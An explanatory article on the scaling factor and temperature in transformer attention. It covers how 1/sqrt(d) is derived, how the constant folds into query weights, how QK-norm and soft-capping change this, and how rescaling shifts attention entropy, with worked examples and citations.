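# Attention Scaling Factors and Temperature as Differences Between Transformer Families

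## What is the scaling factor in attention, and why is it called a temperature?

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and updates those vectors layer by layer. Attention is the step that passes information between tokens. For each token, the model scores the tokens it can draw on, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the tokens' information using those weights.

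Before converting attention scores into weights, the model multiplies every score by the same number, called the scaling factor. Most model families use one over the square root of the number of entries in the vectors that produce the scores. Some drop the square root or use another constant, and a few vary the factor with the length of the text. For a given set of scores, the factor controls whether the weights spread over many tokens or concentrate on one, so comparing attention across families requires knowing its value and where the model applies it.

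### One attention head, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and the attention formula that later models still modify. Each attention layer contains several heads, eight in the paper's base model, which run in parallel and have separate weights.

An attention head multiplies a token's vector by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies every token's vector by two more learned matrices to get a key and a value for each token. Queries and keys have the same length, called the head dimension and written d here. In the base Transformer model, a token's vector had 512 components and d was 64.

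Next, the head takes the dot product of the query with each key by multiplying the two vectors component by component and adding the d products. The result is the raw score, which is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. The head then multiplies each raw score by the scaling factor c. In this plain version, c times the raw score is the effective logit, the number that enters the softmax. Many newer models add normalisations, caps or extra multipliers, and in those models the effective logit is the value after all these steps.

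The softmax turns the effective logits z into attention weights a. For key j among n keys,

a_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_n)).

Every weight is positive and the weights sum to one. A language model that writes from left to right also masks the tokens that come later: it sets their logits to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, and n then counts only the keys that remain. Last, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. For all queries at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the computation is

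Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / sqrt(d)) V.

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding a constant to every logit leaves the weights unchanged. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (Henry, Dachapally and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the logits 760, 752 and 750, which produce exactly the same weights as 12, 4 and 2, with more than 99.9% on the first key in both cases. Multiplying every logit by a scaling factor does change the weights, because it stretches or shrinks the differences.

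### Where 1/sqrt(d) comes from

Additive attention, an older method, computes each score with a small neural network. Unscaled dot products were known to perform about as well as additive attention for small d, but worse for large d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the dot products were growing too large for the softmax to handle, and a short calculation supports this explanation.

Suppose the components of the query and the key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Then each product of a query component and a key component also has mean 0 and variance 1. The raw score is the sum of d such products. They are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the raw score has variance d and standard deviation sqrt(d). Multiplying the score by c multiplies its variance by c squared, so c has to be 1/sqrt(d) to bring the variance back to 1. *Attention mechanisms in neural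 networks* (2026) presents the same steps as a theorem with a proof.

With d = 64, the unscaled scores have a standard deviation of 8. The gap between two keys' scores for the same query has a standard deviation of sqrt(128), or about 11.3. A gap of that size gives one key roughly 80,000 times the weight of the other. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces the gap to 1.4 and the ratio to about 4.

Lopsided attention weights are a problem because they shrink the gradients that training uses to adjust the network's parameters. The gradient of an attention weight a with respect to its own logit is a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 and about 0.001 when a is 0.999. A head that starts out with nearly all of its attention on one arbitrary key therefore gets almost no gradient to move it elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) places this danger early in training, and the calculation covers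 only that period.

The independence assumption holds at initialisation, when the matrices that produce queries and keys contain random numbers. Training weakens it, because a useful head's queries line up with particular keys. In the extreme case where the key equals the query, the raw score is a sum of d squares, each about 1 on average, so it comes to about d. With d = 64, that is 64, compared with a typical size of 8 for unrelated vectors. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) notes in a footnote that training correlates queries and keys, so their dot product scales like d. The paper therefore recommends dividing by d as part of muP (maximal update parametrization), a set of rules for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones.

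The scaling factor also depends on the assumed size of the vectors. The transformer in *nGPT* (2024) rescales queries and keys to length 1, so each component has a variance of about 1/d, and the dot product also has variance 1/d. To bring that variance to 1, the model multiplies the dot product by sqrt(d), whereas the original transformer divides by it.

Unit variance is also not worth pursuing everywhere. Graphcore Research's *Almost-scaled dot-product attention* extends the variance argument to the output of the attention head. Averaging over many values shrinks that output, to a standard deviation of about 0.1 for a sequence of 256 tokens. Graphcore's researchers derived a multiplier that restores it to 1 and used it to train a small character-level model on Shakespeare. The final training loss was 1.4, worse than the 1.2 for ordinary attention, and they had no explanation. The variance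 argument therefore gives a sensible starting size for the logits but doesn't prove that 1/sqrt(d) trains best.

### Why "temperature"

The term "temperature" comes from statistical physics. In the Boltzmann distribution, the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the state's energy, T is the temperature and k is a constant. At high temperature all states become nearly equally likely, and at low temperature the system stays in its lowest-energy states. The softmax has the same form, with logits in place of negative energies. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) includes the temperature in its definition of the softmax, which divides every input by the temperature before exponentiating and normalising.

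Neural networks used softmax temperature before transformers were introduced. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) raises the temperature to soften a large model's output probabilities so that a smaller model can learn from them. A chatbot's "temperature" setting applies the same operation to the softmax used to choose the next token. It does not change the temperature of the attention softmaxes inside the network.

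For attention it is easier to work with the inverse temperature, beta, which multiplies the logits:

a_j = exp(beta · z_j) / (exp(beta · z_1) + ... + exp(beta · z_n)).

A larger beta gives sharper attention. If the softmax takes the raw scores as inputs, the scaling factor c is an inverse temperature, so a head with d = 64 and c = 1/8 applies a softmax at temperature 8 to its raw scores. *Alternatives to the Scaled Dot Product for Attention in the Transformer* (2023) proposes this view, treating the plain dot product as the score and the division by sqrt(d) as part of the softmax, which doesn't change the computed result.

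The terms are used loosely in the literature, so it helps to check whether a given number multiplies or divides the attention scores. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/sqrt(d) a temperature factor, although in the physicist's sense it is an inverse temperature. TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models, stores the reciprocal. Its "attention scale" is a number to divide by, with a default of sqrt(d) (*Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py*, 2026). A larger scale therefore makes attention flatter in that code, but sharper in a formula that multiplies by the scale.

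Describing attention as "sharp" or "flat" calls for a measure, and the usual one is attention entropy. For one query with weights a_1 to a_n it is

H = −(a_1 ln a_1 + a_2 ln a_2 + ... + a_n ln a_n),

in units called nats, because the logarithm is the natural one. Entropy is 0 when one key takes all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n keys share the weight equally. Since the maximum grows with the number of keys, Qu and colleagues divide entropy by ln n before they compare inputs of different sizes.

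### Four keys by hand

Suppose a head with d = 64 computes raw scores of 16, 8, 0 and 0 for four keys. Multiplying them by 1/8 gives effective logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0. At beta = 1, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 12.107, gives the weights. At beta = 2, the logits double to 4, 2, 0 and 0 before exponentiation, as if the scaling factor were 1/4. At beta = 0.5, they halve to 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, which corresponds to a scaling factor of 1/16.

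| Inverse temperature | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 | Entropy (nats) | Share of the maximum, ln 4 = 1.386 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.427 | 0.259 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 1.295 | 93% |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 1.049 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.853 | 0.115 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.515 | 37% |

The exponential of the entropy is the number of equally weighted keys that would give the same entropy. It is about 3.7 at beta = 0.5, 2.9 at beta = 1 and 1.7 at beta = 2.

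The keys rank in the same order in every row, with key 1 first, key 2 second, and keys 3 and 4 tied. The order stays the same at any positive beta, whatever the logits, because the ratio of key i's weight to key j's is exp(beta · (z_i − z_j)), which exceeds 1 exactly when z_i exceeds z_j. Temperature changes only how much weight each key gets, and therefore the head's output. In this example, key 1's value makes up 43%, 61% or 85% of the mix, depending on the temperature.

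### Other parts of attention that affect the logits

The size of the logits depends on the query and key vectors as well as the scaling factor. The dot product of a query and a key equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, point out that the length of a query multiplies all of that query's logits, so it acts as an additional inverse temperature that varies from token to token. The length of a key instead changes how strongly that one token scores with every query.

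Query and key lengths can grow during training until the logits become very large and training becomes unstable. Query-key normalisation, or QK-norm, prevents this by rescaling each query and key to a fixed size before the dot product. Henry and colleagues, who proposed it for machine translation, divided each vector by its length and replaced 1/sqrt(d) with a single learned multiplier. Current language models more often use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its components and then multiplies each component by a learned gain. Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 use QK-norm.

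Soft-capping limits the logits by replacing each logit z with cap · tanh(z/cap), which always lies between −cap and cap. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) uses a cap of 50 in its attention layers, so a logit of 10 becomes 9.9 and a logit of 100 becomes 48. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) describes this as an adaptive temperature. Soft-capping preserves the order of the keys, but it shrinks large logits by a greater proportion than small ones, so no single value of beta reproduces the effect.

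Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, makes the raw score between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Before the dot product, the model rotates successive pairs of components in each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. Rotation does not change a vector's length, so RoPE by itself does not rescale queries or keys.

An attention sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives much of a head's attention regardless of the token's content. Sinks make entropy harder to interpret, because a head can have low entropy when most of its weight is on a sink rather than on a relevant word.

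### The kinds of scaling in use

Several of the constants in the table below come from code. The constant for the largest Gemma 2 model comes from *gemma : more consistent attention scaling for v2 and v3*, a change to llama.cpp, which is software for running open models. The one for Gemma 4 comes from MaxText, Google's library for training language models. The per-layer factor comes from the TransformerLens code for Mistral, a set of GPT-2 models from Stanford unrelated to the company Mistral AI. TabICLv2, the example of a length factor (an extra multiplier that depends on position or context length), is a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data.

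| Kind of scaling | Multiplier on the raw score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1/sqrt(d) | 1/8 at d = 64 | The original transformer's base model |
| 1/d | 1/128 at d = 128 | IBM's Granite, 8-billion-parameter version |
| Another constant | 1/sqrt(144) at d = 128 | Gemma 2, 27-billion-parameter version |
| 1.0 with QK-norm | 1 | Gemma 4 |
| A factor per layer | 1/sqrt(d), divided by the layer's number | Stanford's Mistral GPT-2 models |
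| A factor that depends on length | A learned function of log n, applied to the query | TabICLv2 |

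## Does a model with a different constant compute something different?

A trained model with a different constant usually does not compute something different. In an ordinary attention head, the scaling factor and the query weights affect the logits only through their product, so a model with a smaller factor and proportionally larger query weights computes the same function. The constant matters during training because it affects how quickly the query weights learn. It also limits what a trained model can compute in some architectures that normalise queries and keys or cap the logits.

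### Folding the constant into the query weights

Suppose that in a head with d = 64 and a scaling factor of 1/8, one query has raw scores of 16 and 8 with two keys. The effective logits are 2 and 1, and the attention weights are 0.731 and 0.269. A second head is identical except that its scaling factor is 1/64 and its query weights are eight times as large. Every query is then eight times as long, so the raw scores rise to 128 and 64. Multiplying them by 1/64 gives 2 and 1 again, so the attention weights are the same.

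The same trick works for any pair of constants. If x is a token's vector, W the query weights and k a key, then

c · (xW) · k = c′ · (x · (c/c′)W) · k.

Switching from c to c′ therefore means multiplying the query weights, and the query bias if the model has one, by c/c′, which is called folding. The factor can also be applied to the key weights or split between the two. A constant that differs from layer to layer can be folded the same way, because every layer has its own query weights. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) uses this freedom in its proofs to treat the inverse temperature, the query and key matrices, and the token's vector as a single variable.

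Rescaling also works in models that use RoPE or grouped-query attention. RoPE rotates queries and keys, and scaling a vector before rotating it gives the same result as scaling it afterward. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head, so rescaling the key weights changes the logits of every head in the group. Kim (2026) works through both cases in *Same Function, Different Gradients* and finds that rescaling remains exact if all the query heads in a group share the same scaling factor. Folding the factor into the query weights alone removes that restriction. The remaining rounding error is usually negligible. When Kim rescaled the queries and keys in one layer of GPT-2-large, the most likely next token changed in 0.05% of cases.

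The sharpness of a trained model's attention can be measured from its effective logits but not from its scaling factor alone, because the logits also depend on how large the query and key weights became in training.

### T5 and GPT-Neo: leaving the factor out

Models trained from scratch don't start with the constant folded into their weights. If two models start with query weights from the same random distribution, a factor of 1/64 produces initial logits an eighth as large as a factor of 1/8 does. A designer can correct this by changing either the constant or the initial weights.

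*Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) removes the query matrix and uses a slice of each token's vector as the query. For a model with 12 heads, d = 64 and initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, the paper calculates that raw scores have a standard deviation of 0.0058, compared with 0.0032 in the standard design. It therefore halves the usual scaling factor, to 1/(2·sqrt(d)), to prevent the softmax from saturating early in training. Scores this small are far from saturating the softmax in either design, so the halving only restores roughly the usual starting size.

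T5, a family of text-to-text models from Google, applies no scaling factor (c = 1) and changes the initial weights instead. According to a comment in the code for LongT5, a version for long inputs, the initialisation is there "to avoid scaling before softmax". The comment cites Mesh TensorFlow, a Google library for training large models, and there is a similar comment in the port of T5 in MindNLP, another language-model library. Lightrun's *Initializing attention weights in T5* reproduces the code from a GitHub discussion in which a user asked why queries and keys start out differently.

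In that code, the key weights start with a standard deviation of 1/sqrt(m), where m is the number of components in a token's vector. The query weights start with 1/sqrt(m·d), which is smaller by a factor of sqrt(d). If the components of the token's vector have variance 1, the rest follows in three steps:

1. Each component of a key is a sum of m products, each with variance 1/m, so it has variance 1.
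2. Each component of a query is a sum of m products, each with variance 1/(m·d), so it has variance 1/d.
3. The raw score is a sum of d products, each with variance 1/d, so it has variance 1.

The logits therefore start at the size that 1/sqrt(d) would have given them. With m = 512 and d = 64, the key weights start at about 0.044 and the query weights at about 0.0055, eight times smaller, so the query weights contain the missing factor of 1/8 from the start of training. T5's constant of 1 therefore does not imply that its attention is eight times sharper than that of a model with 1/8. Running T5's trained weights through code that divides the logits by 8 would wrongly apply the reduction twice.

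GPT-Neo, an open alternative to GPT-3 from the research group EleutherAI, is often given as a second example of unscaled attention. Hugging Face's *GPT-Neo* page says EleutherAI built it with Mesh TensorFlow, the library that T5's initialisation comes from. This fits the usual description but doesn't prove it, since a model built with the library could still scale its attention scores. Anyone who needs GPT-Neo's effective logits can check the attention code of the version they are running.

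### How the constant affects training

Suppose the 1/8 and 1/64 heads from the worked example compute the same function, and both then take one more training step on the same data. The gradient of the loss with respect to the query weights contains the scaling factor, so it is an eighth as large in the 1/64 head. Plain gradient descent moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, so the step is also an eighth as large. The head then multiplies the result by a scaling factor that is an eighth as large, so the step changes the logits by only 1/64 as much as in the 1/8 head.

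Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, behaves differently because it divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. The derivation in *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) shows that each weight then moves by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. The query weights in both heads move by the same amount, but those in the 1/64 head are eight times as large, so their relative change and the resulting change in the logits are an eighth as big.

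Adam also adds a small constant, epsilon, to the number it divides by. If gradients shrink to around the size of epsilon, the steps shrink as well. *GQA-μP* (2026) reports this problem when scaling up models and avoids it by lowering epsilon from the usual 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹².

Weight decay pulls weights towards zero during training. One version adds a penalty proportional to the squared weights, so query weights that are eight times as large incur a penalty 64 times as large. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, instead shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. That fraction is the same in both heads, but updates in the 1/64 head are an eighth as large relative to its query weights, so decay has more influence there.

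| Quantity, with identical training settings | Size in the 1/64 head relative to the 1/8 head |
|---|---|
| Effective logits before the step | 1 |
| Query weights | 8 |
| Gradient of the query weights | 1/8 |
| Change in logits when gradient descent updates the queries | 1/64 |
| Change in logits when Adam updates the queries | 1/8 |
| Penalty on squared query weights | 64 |
| Fraction of the query weights that AdamW's decay removes | 1 |

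Different training settings can cancel all of these differences. Under AdamW, the two heads stay equivalent at every step if the 1/64 head's query weights have eight times the learning rate, an eighth of the epsilon and an eighth of the decay coefficient. The decay coefficient must be smaller because AdamW multiplies it by the learning rate. In this sense, choosing a scaling factor amounts to choosing an initial size and a learning rate for the query weights. But developers usually set one learning rate for many matrices, so in practice the constant affects how fast attention learns. The muP argument for 1/d is about how the scaling factor should change as models grow.

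LoRA, a fine-tuning method, offers a close parallel. It multiplies the product of two small trainable matrices by a fixed number and adds the result to a frozen weight matrix. Kim points out that either small matrix can absorb that number, yet its value still affects how well LoRA trains.

### Experiments with networks that compute the same function

In *Architecture Before the Formula*, Rosario Freytes (2026) argues in general terms that two networks can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training. Two experiments from 2026 test this on attention weights.

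Kim started with trained models, including text classifiers, an image classifier and GPT-2. In each attention head, he multiplied the query weights by a number and divided the key weights by the same number, or did the same to the value and output weights. After checking that the predictions had not changed, he measured the gradients again.

Across 66 tests on single layers of the text classifiers, the average gradient size rose by a factor of 2.0 to 3.5. The effect of one gradient-descent step on the product of the paired matrices, to a first approximation, rose by a factor of 10 to 23. The second increase is larger because it depends on the square of the rescaling factor. Multiplying the queries by 4 and dividing the keys by 4 makes the key gradient 4 times as large, and the larger queries then multiply the effect of the resulting change in the keys by 4 again.

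These changes matter to anyone who uses gradient size to judge which heads are important. In the median test, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients was still in the top three after rescaling. In the most extreme case, Kim used gradient size, before and after rescaling, to choose 22 heads to remove from ELECTRA, a text classifier tested on labelling film reviews as positive or negative. The two choices differed in four heads. One pruned model scored 50.9%, about the same as guessing, and the other scored 94.8%.

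Kim chose the rescalings, and the strong ones exceed the imbalances in ordinary models. In the eight public models he checked, factors between 0.84 and 1.08 were enough to balance the paired weights. Milder rescaling still had an effect. In 324 further tests on one classifier, an average of 79% of the top three heads stayed in place under the mildest setting and 51% under the strongest. Multiplying the size of a head's weights by the size of their gradient removed the disagreement in all 66 tests. The same correction works for a folded constant, because making the weights eight times larger makes the gradient eight times smaller and leaves the product unchanged.

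Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, followed such networks through training. He took a two-layer, four-head transformer and made a copy, applying the same random rotation to the query and key weights of each head. Rotating queries and keys together leaves their dot products unchanged, so the two models started with the same outputs, apart from rounding error. He trained both to add numbers modulo 47, using the same data in the same order for 1,500 steps. As a control, he also trained an unrotated copy with random changes of about 10⁻⁷ to its weights.

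The table shows how far apart the twins' outputs were on held-out problems, relative to the size of the outputs.

| Optimiser | Difference at the start | After 1 step | After 100 steps | After 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Rotation | 0.0036 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Adam | Tiny noise | 0.0000003 | 0.000017 | 0.000016 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | Rotation | 0.0000003 | 0.000037 | 0.000020 |
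| Adam with one shared gradient scale | Rotation | 0.0000002 | 0.000004 | 0.000004 |

Adam separated the rotated twins at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as the noise did, because it rescales each component of the gradient separately and a rotation mixes the components. When Singh replaced the separate scales with one shared scale, the twins stayed together. By the end of training under ordinary Adam, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%, so the twins had learned different attention patterns, not just rotated versions of the same one. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.0023. In a larger model trained on text, the rotated twins also separated at the first step but ended with almost equal losses of 1.579 and 1.585.

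The first training step gives the clearest evidence, because small errors can grow over a long run. Under Muon, a newer optimiser, the rotated twins ended 0.85 apart, but copies that differed only by noise ended 0.87 apart.

Singh's twins differ by a rotation rather than a change of scale, so they are only indirect evidence about scaling factors. He proves that, among the invertible changes that preserve the query-key product, only rotations and reflections always preserve the total squared size of the weights. Rescaling changes that total and, unlike a rotation, also alters the steps of plain gradient descent. But the effects of rescaling are easier to undo. Adjusting the training settings for the query weights can keep two rescaled models matched as they train under Adam, whereas changing the learning rate of a whole matrix cannot undo a rotation's effect.

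### Where folding stops working

With QK-norm, the projection weights can no longer absorb the constant. Gemma 4 multiplies a token's vector by the query weights and then applies RMSNorm to the result, according to code quoted in *On Gemma 4, v_proj does not exist on 5 of the 30*, a community report written by the AI model Claude. If the query weights are eight times as large, RMSNorm divides by a number that is also eight times as large, and the query stays the same. The forum post *Eliminate pre-attention RMSNorm in Gemma 4 via scale invariance + weight folding* proposes removing an earlier normalisation step because the later one would cancel its effect on scale anyway.

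The constant can go into the learned gain instead, because the gain acts after the normalisation. Multiplying every component of the query gain by 8 has the same effect as multiplying the scaling factor by 8, which is why Gemma 4 can use a factor of 1. The concerns about learning speed then apply to the gain. A typical Adam step is the same size whether the gain is 1 or 8, so the larger gain changes more slowly relative to its size.

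Without a learned gain or some other learned multiplier, the constant sets a hard limit on the logits. After RMSNorm, a query or key has length sqrt(d), so the raw score lies between −d and d, and the effective logit between −cd and cd. At d = 128, a factor of 1/sqrt(d) allows logits up to about 11.3 in either direction, which is enough to put almost all the weight on one key. A factor of 1/d limits them to between −1 and 1. With 1,000 keys, the most weight any one key could then receive is

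e / (e + 999/e) ≈ 0.7%.

Training could not make such a head concentrate on a single token. The learned multiplier in Henry and colleagues' version of QK-norm avoids this problem.

With soft-capping, a change in c can be folded into the query weights only if the model multiplies the raw score by c before applying the cap, because the cap then receives the same number. With a cap of 50, as in Gemma 2, a logit of 100 becomes 48.2, and doubling it after the cap gives 96.4. Doubling the query weights instead raises the logit to 200 before the cap, which reduces it to just under 50. Larger query weights can reproduce the later doubling only if the cap also changes from 50 to 100. For small logits the two orders give similar results: a logit of 10 becomes 19.7 if the doubling comes after the cap and 19.0 if it comes before.

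A length factor cannot be folded into fixed weights if it varies while the model is running. Suppose a model multiplies its logits by ln n / ln 1,000, where n is the number of keys. The multiplier is 1 for 1,000 keys and 2 for a million. Doubling the query weights would give the right logits at a million keys, but it would also double the logits at 1,000 keys, where they should not change. If developers instead choose one multiplier when they extend a model's context window and apply it to inputs of every length, it can be folded into the weights.

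## How far does a change of scale move attention entropy?

Increasing the scale lowers a head's attention entropy, and how much depends on how widely the logits differ among the keys that receive weight. In a head with 4,096 keys and moderately spread logits, a 7% increase in scale lowers the entropy from about 6.3 nats to 6.0. An eightfold increase leaves nearly all the weight on one or two keys. These figures apply when the query and key weights are fixed, since training at the new scale can cancel the change.

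### The exact response

Let z_j be a head's effective logits as it normally runs, and let beta multiply them, so that beta = 1 is the unmodified head. Write Z for the sum of the exponentials exp(beta · z_j), and m for the average logit when each key counts in proportion to its attention weight. Since ln a_j = beta · z_j − ln Z, the definition of entropy becomes

H = ln Z − beta · m.

As beta increases, ln Z grows at the rate m. The average m itself grows at the rate Var(z), the variance of the logits under the attention weights, so the product beta · m grows at the rate m + beta · Var(z). The two terms in m cancel, which leaves

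dH/d(beta) = −beta · Var(z), where Var(z) = Σ a_j z_j² − (Σ a_j z_j)².

*Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) proves this for a memory network that retrieves stored patterns with a softmax. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for temperature, which is that entropy rises with temperature at a rate equal to the variance divided by the temperature cubed.

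The four-key example from earlier can be used to check this. Its logits were 2, 1, 0 and 0, and its weights were 0.610, 0.225, 0.083 and 0.083, so the weighted variance is 0.577. A 10% increase in beta should therefore lower the entropy by about 0.058 nats. When we recompute the softmax, the entropy falls from 1.049 to 0.990 nats, which is close to the estimate.

For small changes, each 1% increase in the scale lowers entropy by about 1% of the variance of the effective logits, in nats. Entropy barely changes in a nearly uniform head, because its logits are almost equal and their variance is tiny. It also barely changes in a head fixed on one token, because the other keys may have much lower logits but carry almost no weight, so they add little to the variance. Entropy changes most in heads that divide their weight among keys with clearly different logits, because a larger scale moves a lot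 of weight from the lower logits to the higher ones. In the four-key example, the variance of the effective logits is 0.18 at beta = 0.5, 0.58 at beta = 1 and 0.84 at beta = 2, but only 0.02 at beta = 8.

### Gaussian logits and the freezing point

The exact formula requires every logit of the head. A rougher estimate needs only the number of keys n and the standard deviation s of the logits, if the logits behave like independent draws from one Gaussian distribution. Weighting a Gaussian by exp(beta · z) shifts its centre up by beta · s² and leaves its width unchanged. The variance under the attention weights therefore stays at s², and the slope of the entropy is −beta · s². Starting from H = ln n at beta = 0 and adding up the slope gives

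H ≈ ln n − (beta · s)²/2.

This approximation fails once beta · s reaches about sqrt(2 ln n). It centres the attention weight on keys whose logits lie beta · s standard deviations above the average, but the highest of n Gaussian logits lies only about sqrt(2 ln n) standard deviations above it. From that point on, the weight concentrates on the few keys with the highest logits, which is called freezing. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) derives the freezing point from the random energy model, which comes from statistical physics and gives every state a random Gaussian energy. The freezing point rises slowly as the context gets longer.

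For a head with n = 4,096 and s = 2, the maximum entropy is ln 4,096, or 8.32 nats, and the freezing point is 4.08. At beta = 1 the entropy is about 8.32 − 2 = 6.32 nats. The multipliers in the table come from design choices: 1.069 and 0.943 from Gemma, 1.296 from a length factor, and 8 and 1/8 from the ratio between 1/sqrt(d) and 1/d at d = 64.

| Multiplier on the logits | beta · s | Entropy (nats) | Share of the maximum | Equally weighted keys with the same entropy |
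|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.25 | 8.29 | 99.6% | 3,970 |
| 0.943 | 1.89 | 6.54 | 79% | 692 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 6.32 | 76% | 554 |
| 1.069 | 2.14 | 6.03 | 73% | 417 |
| 1.296 | 2.59 | 4.96 | 60% | 142 |
| 8 | 16.00 | Frozen, about 0.5 | 6% | 1.7 |

Entropy is the logarithm of the equivalent number of keys, so a modest change in nats can mean a large change in that number. The multiplier of 1.069 removes 0.29 nats, which cuts the equivalent number of keys by a quarter, and the multiplier of 1.296 cuts it by three quarters.

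At a multiplier of 8, the Gaussian formula would give −120 nats, which is impossible. The estimate for the frozen head comes from the limit of very many keys. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) analyses this limit by treating each row of attention weights as a random energy model. Past the freezing point, the squared attention weights sum on average to 1 minus the ratio of the freezing point to beta · s, which here is 1 − 4.08/16, or about 0.745. The sum would be 1 if a single key received all the attention and 1/4,096 if attention were uniform. In the same limit, the average entropy is about 0.5 nats.

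With a finite number of keys, the change is gradual. Giorlandino and Goldt expect their predictions to be accurate only up to half the freezing point, which is 2.04 in this example. Above that, a few of the highest logits strongly influence the softmax's denominator, so results vary between sets of keys. The unmodified head is just below this limit, but a multiplier of 1.296 takes it above, so the figure of 4.96 is rough. The true average is higher because the formula includes rare, very high logits that a sample of 4,096 keys usually lacks. In simulations with various finite numbers of keys and vector lengths, *Attention over noisy examples* (2026) found that the concentration of the weights followed the random energy model's curve without any fitted parameters.

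### Sinks, position and clusters

The Gaussian formula assumes that the logits are independent and have the same mean and spread for every key. An attention sink violates this assumption because its logit is far above the rest. The table below compares heads with 4,096 keys before and after multiplying the logits by 1.069. In the heads with a sink, all the other keys have equal logits.

| Head | Variance of the logits under the weights | Entropy before (nats) | Entropy after (nats) |
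|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian logits, s = 0.25 | 0.06 | 8.29 | 8.28 |
| Gaussian logits, s = 2 | 4.0 | 6.32 | 6.03 |
| 50% of the weight on a sink | 17.3 | 4.85 | 3.65 |
| 99% on a sink | 1.7 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 99.99% on a sink | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The head with half its weight on a sink loses 1.2 nats of entropy, about four times as much as the Gaussian head with s = 2. The other 4,095 tokens keep the same weights relative to one another, so the whole change comes from the sink's share rising from 50% to 64%. Removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to one gives an entropy of 8.32 nats both before and after the change of scale.

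A head must also be extremely concentrated before a change of scale stops affecting its entropy. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves that one of n keys can take a share 1 − ε of the weight only if the highest and lowest logits differ by at least ln((n − 1)(1 − ε)/ε). For one key among 4,096 to take 99% of the weight, this gap must be at least 12.9. Even then, a small percentage increase in the gap more than halves the entropy, although the fall is only 0.08 nats.

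Position also breaks the assumption. If a head strongly favours recent tokens, most of the 4,096 keys get almost no weight. If it effectively attends to only the latest 256, again with s = 2, the entropy is about ln 256 − 2, or 3.5 nats instead of 6.3, and the freezing point falls from 4.08 to 3.33. Causal masking has a similar effect on averages over a text, because early queries have few keys.

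The logits can also form clusters. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured logits in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 1–2% of heads that find relevant passages in a long input. Tokens in the passage with the answer had logits averaging 7 to 10 higher than those of filler text, but only 2 to 3 higher than those of passages on the same topic without the answer. In such a head, the effect of a change of scale depends mostly on how many tokens each cluster contains and how far apart the clusters are, which a single standard deviation does not capture.

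Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, drop the Gaussian assumption and instead count the keys N(t) within each distance t below the top logit, including the top key. The critical value of beta is the largest value of ln N(t)/t. They prove that, as n grows, a beta far above this value drives entropy to zero, while a beta far below it leaves the top two keys with almost equal weights. In the head with half its weight on a sink, all the other keys lie 8.32 below the top, so the critical value is ln 4,096/8.32 = 1. The unmodified head is therefore at its transition, which is why it reacts so strongly to a change of scale. For Gaussian logits with s = 2, the critical value is about 2, which agrees with the freezing point of 4.08.

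The Gaussian model still captures some broad behaviour of trained models. *Scale-invariant attention* (Anson, Wang and Aitchison, 2025) compared independent Gaussian logits with logits from trained models and found that, when the logits were not rescaled, attention spread out in both as the context grew.

Judging by their entropy, some heads in trained models are beyond the freezing point. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, measured each head's entropy in two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo-2, on about 200,000 tokens of text in sequences of 2,048. They simulated Gaussian logits at the freezing point and used the resulting entropy as a threshold. They did not apply the freezing point directly to the standard deviation of the real logits, because those need not be independent or Gaussian. In Pythia-12B,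 later-layer heads tended to fall below the threshold, and some had extremely low entropy. Smaller Pythia models and OLMo-2-13B showed the same pattern. The measurement includes the first token, so a head fixed on a sink also counts as frozen.

### Running a trained model at another scale

Changing a trained model's attention scale without further training changes entropy in the first layer exactly as the derivative predicts, provided that the multiplier acts on the final logits, after any cap. The calculation is only approximate in later layers, because changing attention in the first layer changes the token vectors that the next layer receives, and so its queries and keys.

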